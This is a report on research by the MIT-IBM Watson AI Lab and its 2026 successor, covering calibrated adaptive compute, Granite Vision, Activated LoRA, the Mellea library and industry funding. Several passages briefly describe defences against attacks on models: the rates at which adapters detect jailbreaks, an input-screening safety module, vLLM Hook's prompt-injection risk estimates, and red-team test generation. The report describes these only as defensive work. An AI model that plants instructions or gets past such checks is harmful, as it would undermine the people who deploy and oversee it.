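The estimate of p comes from a process reward model, a separate model that scores partial solutions. The team found that these reward models were badly overconfident, especially on hard problems, which can make the system stop too early. If the reward model estimates p at 0.5 when it is actually 0.1, the system stops after 7 attempts, and its chance of having found a correct answer is 52% instead of 99%.

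To correct this, the team took 500 training problems, had a language model start solving them, and had it finish each partial solution many times. The share of correct endings gave a direct estimate of p. They retrained the scorer's output layer to predict a range for p instead of a single value, and used the low end of the range (the 10% quantile) to decide the number of attempts. Using the middle of the range would lead to too few attempts on about half the problems.

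The researchers tested the method on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and on the 2024 and 2025 exams from AIME, an American competition with much harder problems. They set a limit of 64 attempts.

| Test and model | One attempt | 64 attempts | Adaptive | Share of the 64 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 83.7% | 23% |
| MATH500, Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 46.2% | 64% |
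| AIME, Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.9% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 91% |
| AIME, R1-Qwen-7B | 14.1% | 26.7% | 18.0% | 96% |

On MATH500, the method saved a lot of computation for a small loss of accuracy. With the original, overconfident scorer, the system made only about one attempt at each problem and lost nearly all the benefit of repeated attempts. On AIME, the method used almost the full budget, so it saved little computation. The large gain for one model and large loss for the other on AIME are probably mostly due to chance, because the two years of exams contain only 60 questions.

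The team also applied the idea partway through a solution, changing how many partial solutions the model continued at each step. On MATH500, this raised R1-Qwen-7B's score from 82.8% to 87.4% while using 37% of the usual computation. MIT News reported savings of up to half in *A smarter way for large language models to think about hard problems*, but across the paper's experiments they ranged from nothing to about three-quarters. All the experiments were in mathematics, where final answers are easy to check. Park and colleagues left code and AI agents for future work.

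A scorer can be well calibrated even when most of the model's answers are wrong. On AIME, the corrected scorer's estimates of success for Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model in the study, were off by an average of 0.4 percentage points, down from 24. The error was this small because the model almost always failed and the scorer now predicted failure. The model used all 64 attempts on every problem and got 1.7% of them right.

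Calibration also describes a group of answers, and may not help a user judge any one of them. A model that gets 70% of questions right and reports 70% confidence every time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence does not help a user find the wrong 30%. Park and colleagues therefore also reported the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence estimate and the outcome. This model would score 0.21, and one that was certain and right every time would score 0.

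Calibrated confidence gives a system a sensible basis for deciding what to do next. It could decline to answer, ask a person or pass the question to a stronger model. Park and colleagues mention declining hopeless problems or passing them on, but their system instead uses the maximum computation on them.

### Granite Vision

The lab's clearest contribution to a released IBM model was helping it read documents. Business reports are full of charts and tables, which multimodal models often misinterpreted, according to IBM Research's *IBM Granite now has eyes*. IBM released the first Granite Vision model in early 2025 under the same permissive licence as its language models.

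*Granite Vision* (2025) describes a model with three parts and about 3 billion weights in total. An encoder turns an image into lists of numbers. A projector, a much smaller network, converts these into a form that can be processed alongside text by a Granite language model with 2 billion weights, which generates the answer. The team first trained the projector alone, then the projector and language model together, and used finer image grids in the later stages. The team also took information from several layers of the encoder, because small details matter more in a form or a chart than in a photograph.

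The training data included about 13 million images and 80 million instructions, many of them synthetic. IBM collected 85 million document pages and had Mixtral 8x22B, a larger relative of the teacher model in LAB, write questions and answers about a sample of them. Mixtral could read only text, so the team replaced each chart with a table of its data and each picture with a caption. The process produced 20 million question-and-answer pairs from 2.4 million pages.

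The first results for charts were disappointing. Mixtral had no access to the chart images, so it could not generate questions about the colour of a line, and most of its questions were about single values. The team therefore drew new charts from tables, gave Mixtral the colours and markers used, and added rows and columns of precomputed sums, averages and maximums. Mixtral could then generate harder questions without doing the arithmetic, which it did unreliably. The team tried using stronger multimodal models to filter out invented answers but decided that the benefit did not justify the extra computation, so some of the 20 million pairs are probably wrong.

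A separate safety module flags harmful inputs using a small set of the model's internal attention signals that best separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Like SASA, it uses what the model already represents, but it screens the input rather than steering the output as SASA does.

The paper's byline is IBM Research, but in an early 2025 newsletter the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab wrote that "many Lab researchers" had developed the model with IBM staff. This links the lab to Granite more directly than most of the efficiency methods do, because its researchers worked on the model itself. One core contributor was Jovana Kondic, an MIT PhD student who later joined the lab's first summer internship programme. Hinkel (2025) profiled the programme's students in *Charting the future of AI, from safer answers to faster thinking*.

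The Granite Vision team reported that its model had the best results for its size on established tests of document understanding and on LiveXiv. LiveXiv guards against memorised answers by drawing its questions from newly posted scientific papers, which are unlikely to be in a model's training data. It is not independent of the lab, because the team that built it included the lab researchers Leonid Karlinsky and Mikhail Yurochkin.

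Later versions focused on extracting data. According to IBM's *Granite Vision Models*, the company trained version 4.0 partly on ChartNet, a collection of 1.7 million synthetic charts, each with its code, data table and summary. That version got 85.5% exactly right on VAREX, a test of pulling named fields out of documents. This put it third among models with 2 to 4 billion weights in March 2026, according to IBM's *Granite 4.0 3B Vision*.

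The current version, 5.0, has 4 billion weights, and IBM published compressed copies of it in early December 2026. It still combines an encoder, a projector and a Granite language model. The main change is a round of reinforcement learning after the usual training on examples, according to Local Model Watch's *「granite-vision-5.0-4b-GGUF」4Bの文書理解ビジョン言語モデル* (2026), which summarises IBM's documentation. Each task has its own reward. For a chart, the reward is the similarity between the table the model produces and the real one, and for an invoice, it is the share of fields that match exactly. These rewards measure agreement with a known answer, so an output doesn't score higher just for sounding convincing.

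IBM reports that the model extracts data from charts and forms better than version 4.1, and from tables at least as well. When a document does not contain a requested field, the model can return "null" instead of inventing a value. An 8-bit version needs about 4 GB of memory.

### Learning from sound, pictures and video

Granite Vision learned from enormous numbers of written questions and answers. James Glass of MIT and a team of IBM speech and vision researchers have spent years trying to train models with far fewer labels. Glass said in Hinkel's *Q&A* (2026) that the team began by giving a model pictures with spoken captions, some matching and some not, and no text. The model learned from these pairs to associate the sound of the word "lighthouse" with pictures of lighthouses. Glass compared this training to reading a picture book to a child.

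The team then moved on to other sounds and to video, as the papers listed in ML Anthology's *Glass, James* show. *Spoken Moments* (2021) paired videos with spoken descriptions. *Everything at Once* (2022) combined several kinds of data to search for videos, and *What, When and Where?* (2024) used narrated instructional videos to find where and when an action takes place. Rogerio Feris, Samuel Thomas and Hilde Kuehne of IBM co-wrote both later papers. Narration is useful because it already comes with the video, but people often describe a step before or after they do it, so the words and pictures match only loosely.

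Large language models changed the problem because they already had a great deal of knowledge in text. The team wanted to connect that knowledge to sight and sound without paying for large amounts of annotation. Yoon Kim's group at the lab found that language models process different kinds of data through a shared "semantic hub", organised by meaning, which suggests why this may be feasible.

By 2026 the team was building public benchmarks around the failures of leading multimodal models and developing methods to fix those failures with little labelled data. Asked why he studied models' weaknesses instead of scaling models up, Glass said the weaknesses appear "even in big ones". He said a developer with an unlimited budget could buy the annotations needed to fix them, but he would like models to learn more on their own. He also thinks some abilities are present in a model and then disappear,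 perhaps because of later fine-tuning. In such cases the task is to restore the ability, which may not require a larger model.

The project's recent subjects include full-duplex models, which can listen while they speak, and test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model keeps learning from the questions it receives in use. In a common form of test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers a question several times and is rewarded for the most frequent answer. This removes the need for labels, but it works only if the model gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong one. Otherwise, training reinforces the wrong answer, and a benchmark with known answers is one of the few ways to detect this. Glass called the team's public benchmarks "a lasting artifact" of the collaboration.

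## The last stated priorities and the successor lab, October 2025 to December 2026

Six months before the lab closed, MIT's *Creating AI that matters* (October 2025) reported that most of that year's research portfolio was aimed at features or products for IBM, uses for the lab's corporate members, or other real-world applications. The last category included AI hardware and biomedical models as well as language models, so the statement doesn't show how much of the work was for IBM.

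Sriram Raghavan, then IBM's chair of the lab, called for "useful and efficient intelligence", meaning efficient models that users can easily adapt to a particular field. Cox said that smaller, more specialised models and tools were having "an outsized impact", especially in combination. He gave an economic reason the following May, in IBM Research's *IBM charts a new research path with MIT*. He estimated that a year after a large model appears, developers can match it with one a tenth of its size, so whoever pays to build the biggest model leads only briefly. The argument suits IBM, which builds small models, and it doesn't account for customers who will pay for that lead.

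Cox also said in October that the effect of MIT-IBM research on IBM's language models "cannot be overstated". MIT gave Granite Vision as the example, rather than one of the text-only Granite models.

### The worry about company money

Company funding can narrow academic research by drawing professors toward problems the company wants solved soon. IBM supplied the lab's main funding and half the people who chose its projects. Academics also have few alternatives. Cox said that AI was already "increasingly industry-dominated" when he was a professor at Harvard, because of the resources the research required, and that the dominance had become far worse since.

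In March 2026 MIT published interviews with five faculty members who had joined lab projects early in their careers. Jacob Andreas, who studies language, said his first project "was the thing that let me launch my lab". His field was then turning to large language models and suddenly needed much more computing power, which the lab had. Chuchu Fan, who works on robotics and control, said her early projects with the lab "largely shaped my own research agenda". Her group went from planning robots' movements to building language-model agents that plan trips. She meant this as praise, but critics of industry funding fear much the same kind of influence. Nobody can know whether the lab narrowed her research, because that depends on what she would have studied otherwise.

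The lab argued that joint work connects long-term questions with deployment. MIT's October article cited a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which found that companies focus more on the short term and universities on the long term. MIT took this as support for partnerships like the lab. But the panel also wanted academics to give "independent advice" about industry's results and their consequences, which is harder when a company is paying them.

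Cox argued that practical problems often lead to general insights, and recalled an MIT professor who liked working with IBM because it drove him toward interesting problems. Some of the lab's work supports this. Justin Solomon's group still worked on theoretical problems in geometry, and Uhler and Shah were still studying cause and effect. However, all this testimony comes from the partners or from researchers who benefited from the lab. Comparing how research topics changed among professors with and without company funding would provide much stronger evidence.

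### The April 2026 launch

On 29 April 2026 IBM (2026) and MIT announced the successor lab, with three research areas. Each has one leader from MIT and one from IBM, as MIT and IBM's *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI* set out:

| Area | MIT co-lead | IBM co-lead |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Jacob Andreas | Kenney Ng |
| Algorithms | Vinod Vaikuntanathan | Vasileios Kalantzis |
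| Quantum | Aram Harrow | Hanhee Paik |

Oliva and Cox stayed on as directors, and Chandrakasan and Huttenlocher remained MIT's chair and co-chair. IBM replaced Raghavan, its vice president for AI research, with Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research. Gambetta's field is quantum computing, according to the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Who we are*.

The 2017 plans included quantum computing, but Cox described the early projects as few and "mostly theoretical". By 2029, IBM now intends to deliver a fault-tolerant quantum computer, one that keeps working despite errors in its parts. Cox cautioned that such machines will not speed up everything, because an ordinary processor is hard to beat at most tasks. For certain problems, though, a quantum computer could find answers that would otherwise take lifetimes.

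The successor lab plans to develop quantum algorithms for chemistry, biology and materials science. It will also study the mathematics of machine learning, optimisation and physical simulation, with possible uses from weather forecasting to supply chains.

In AI, the partners named three priorities:

- "small, efficient, modular language model architectures"
- new computing paradigms for AI
- business systems for settings where "reliability, transparency, and trust are essential"

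Raghavan and Cox had asked for much the same in October. The launch therefore widened the partnership's remit without changing direction in AI.

### Timing, money and final figures

The partners announced the original lab on 7 September 2017, so ten years would have taken it to September 2027, but they replaced it about 16 months before then. Chandrakasan spoke of working together "over the next 10 years", and IBM Research wrote of a "new agreement".

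MIT and IBM gave no funding figure in their launch announcement, nor did Cox in the May interview, and none of them explained what happened to the rest of the original $240 million. If IBM had spent the $240 million evenly, about $32 million would have been left for those 16 months. IBM may have moved any remainder into the new agreement, or it may have had nothing left. Chandrakasan's words suggest another long commitment, but they are not a published promise of money.

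In its closing figures for the lab, MIT counted more than 210 projects, involving over 150 MIT faculty members and over 200 IBM researchers. They produced more than 1,500 peer-reviewed articles and 61 patent disclosures, up from 54 in October. A disclosure reports an invention and is not yet a patent. The lab had funded more than 500 students and postdoctoral researchers. Its industry members had put 54 innovations to use, but MIT did not name the innovations or explain what counted as use. The figures show that the lab was large and productive, but they are much weaker evidence of how much it changed the field or IBM's products.

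### Activated LoRA: adapters that share a cache

MIT and IBM did not name any existing project under their AI priorities, but two lines of work at IBM fit them closely. One is Activated LoRA, which adds specialised skills to a model without slowing it down much.

A developer can specialise a language model by training a small adapter without changing the model's weights. In the common form, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the adapter adds a correction Δ to a table of weights W. The correction is the product of two thin tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, but the two thin tables for a correction of rank 8 hold only 65,536 in total.

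The trouble comes when a system switches adapters in the middle of a conversation. With LoRA, the keys are

K = X(W + Δ)

where X represents the tokens so far, and the values change in the same way. The adapter therefore can't use the key-value cache that the base model has already built, and the system has to process the whole conversation again. If five adapters check one answer, it does this five times.

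Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, made a small change. The correction applies only after a short sequence of tokens that switches the adapter on:

K = XW before the switch, and K = X(W + Δ) after it

Each token in these models draws only on earlier tokens. The team proved that every internal state up to the switch is therefore the same as in the base model, so the adapter can use the existing cache. For a conversation of 10,000 tokens, rebuilding the cache takes about 50 million comparisons in each attention head, while processing 20 new tokens against the existing cache takes about 200,000.

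The base model can also reuse a cache that an adapter made. For example, an adapter can check a user's message for an attack, and the base model can then answer from the same cache. Only the adapter's own output, which is usually short, needs processing again.

The drawback is that the adapter can't reshape earlier text to suit its task, so it sometimes needs a higher rank. Greenewald and colleagues compared both kinds of adapter on seven tasks with four models. Ordinary LoRA was ahead by an average of 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance, but individual results varied widely. On one Hindi task, an 8-billion-weight Llama model scored 86% with LoRA and 35% with Activated LoRA. On a question-writing task, the same model scored 52% with LoRA and 89% with Activated LoRA. The experiment found no consistent loss of accuracy, but it was too noisy to rule out a modest one.

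In a test on Granite 3.2, Activated LoRA was slightly worse than LoRA at detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safety rules. The LoRA adapter caught 89.8% of them and the Activated LoRA adapter caught 86.3%, so Activated LoRA missed about a third more.

In *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) built the method into vLLM, open-source software for running language models. vLLM stores the cache in blocks and labels each block using its tokens, the blocks before it and the adapter in use. The team left the adapter out of the label for blocks before the adapter switched on, so the base model and its adapters could reuse one another's cached blocks.

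Li and colleagues timed models of 8, 70 and 123 billion weights, with each adapter writing 16 tokens. On prompts of 65,000 tokens, the adapter's step ran up to 58 times faster than with ordinary LoRA, and its first token appeared over 100 times sooner. These figures exclude the time the base model takes to write its answer, so a user would notice a smaller gain. The team used random adapters and prompts, which is reasonable for measuring speed, but left tests on realistic tasks for future work. When long requests arrived too quickly, the cache filled up, the system overwrote old blocks, and much of the advantage disappeared.

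### Mellea and the price of a weak checker

Mellea is an open-source library for writing programs that call a language model only where they need one. Nathan Fulton, who built it with Hendrik Strobelt, told IBM Research that a system with a 10% failure rate is unacceptable if nobody knows where it will fail. Their remedy is a loop they call "instruct-validate-repair". A developer splits a job into small steps and attaches requirements to each. The program sends an instruction to the model, checks the result, and has the model repair it if it doesn't meet a requirement.

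Strobelt's example is an invitation to an office party that must be engaging and no longer than 100 words. Ordinary code can count the words, but a person or another call to a model has to judge whether the invitation is engaging. For that requirement, the loop's results depend on how accurate the judgment is.

IBM promotes modularity partly as an answer to this problem. IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* introduced Granite Libraries, three collections of adapters for tasks such as rewriting queries, spotting invented answers and checking requirements. The adapters can use either ordinary or Activated LoRA. Granite Switch, an experimental toolkit, combines them with a base Granite model and adds a layer that turns on the right adapter when a special token appears. Mellea inserts that token and lets developers call each adapter as an ordinary Python function.

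The requirement checker is an adapter for judging whether an answer followed its instructions. It raised the balanced accuracy of Granite 4.1's 3-billion-weight model on this task from 51% to 84%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on good and bad answers, so guessing scores 50%.

Suppose a model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, and the checker judges both good and bad answers correctly 84% of the time. It accepts about 2 of the 10 bad answers and sends back about 14 of the 90 good ones, so only about 2% of the accepted answers are wrong, instead of 10%. If the checker were right 51% of the time, 9.6% of the accepted answers would be wrong, and the loop would use a lot of computation for very little improvement.

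IBM Research overstated what these tools do when it wrote that they turn unpredictable text generation into a "reliable, deterministic programming function". Mellea can force an output into the right format, but the answer may still be false.

### Links to the lab and to Granite

In a 2025 newsletter, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab credited the Mellea library to Cox and his team, including Fulton and Strobelt, both of whom the successor lab lists among its people. Activated LoRA is less clearly the lab's own work. Cox co-wrote the original paper, but all its authors gave their affiliation as IBM Research. MIT and IBM researchers did the work on vLLM together, and one of them, Navid Azizan, is also on the successor lab's list.

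IBM states that it uses both in Granite products, although IBM Research introduced those products without crediting the lab. Cox linked Mellea and Granite Libraries in the May interview about the successor lab. It is still an inference that the partners had these projects in mind when they wrote "modular" and "reliability" in the launch announcement.

One adapter has a more specific link to the lab. Greenewald and colleagues trained a version of Granite 3.2 with 8 billion weights to report its certainty on a scale from 0 to 9, using estimates from Thermometer, the calibration method, as the correct answers. The adapter's scores differed from Thermometer's estimates by half a step on average, or about 5 percentage points. This figure doesn't account for errors in Thermometer's own estimates, which the adapter can copy. Granite Libraries include certainty scoring for Granite 4.1 that quite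 possibly descends from this adapter, but IBM Research did not explain how it trained the newer one.

### Work reported in autumn 2026

*From MIT to IBM, expediting AI and quantum deployment* (Hinkel, September 2026) profiled three researchers who had worked with the lab while at MIT and then joined IBM. One of them, Zhang-Wei Hong, studies reinforcement learning, particularly curiosity-driven exploration, which he has used to generate test cases that expose weaknesses in language models.

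Hong is now working on models that improve during deployment by updating their own weights, an aim close to the test-time learning in Glass's multimodal project. He said the framework would be the first of its kind "if successful", and Hinkel reported no results. The approach is in tension with the priority on reliability because developers normally test a model before release, and a model that keeps changing its weights may soon behave differently from the version they tested.

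Irene Ko, who led the SASA work on toxic text under the name Ching-Yun Ko, is trying to get safety methods into the software that companies use to run models. Her project, vLLM Hook, is a plug-in that reads a model's internal signals as it generates text and uses them to estimate, for example, the risk of a hallucination or of prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions for the model in its input text. MIT contrasted this with low-rank adapters, which add extra steps to monitor a model. Ko's project and Granite Libraries are thus two ways to do some of the same checks. MIT wrote that hers "could provide significant cost savings" but gave no measurements.

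The third researcher, Srinivasan Arunachalam, works on quantum machine learning. With the lab, he helped prove guarantees for learning how a quantum system behaves from measurements. He also worked on a proof that quantum computers can have an advantage in some kinds of machine learning, if certain problems are as hard for ordinary computers as most researchers believe.
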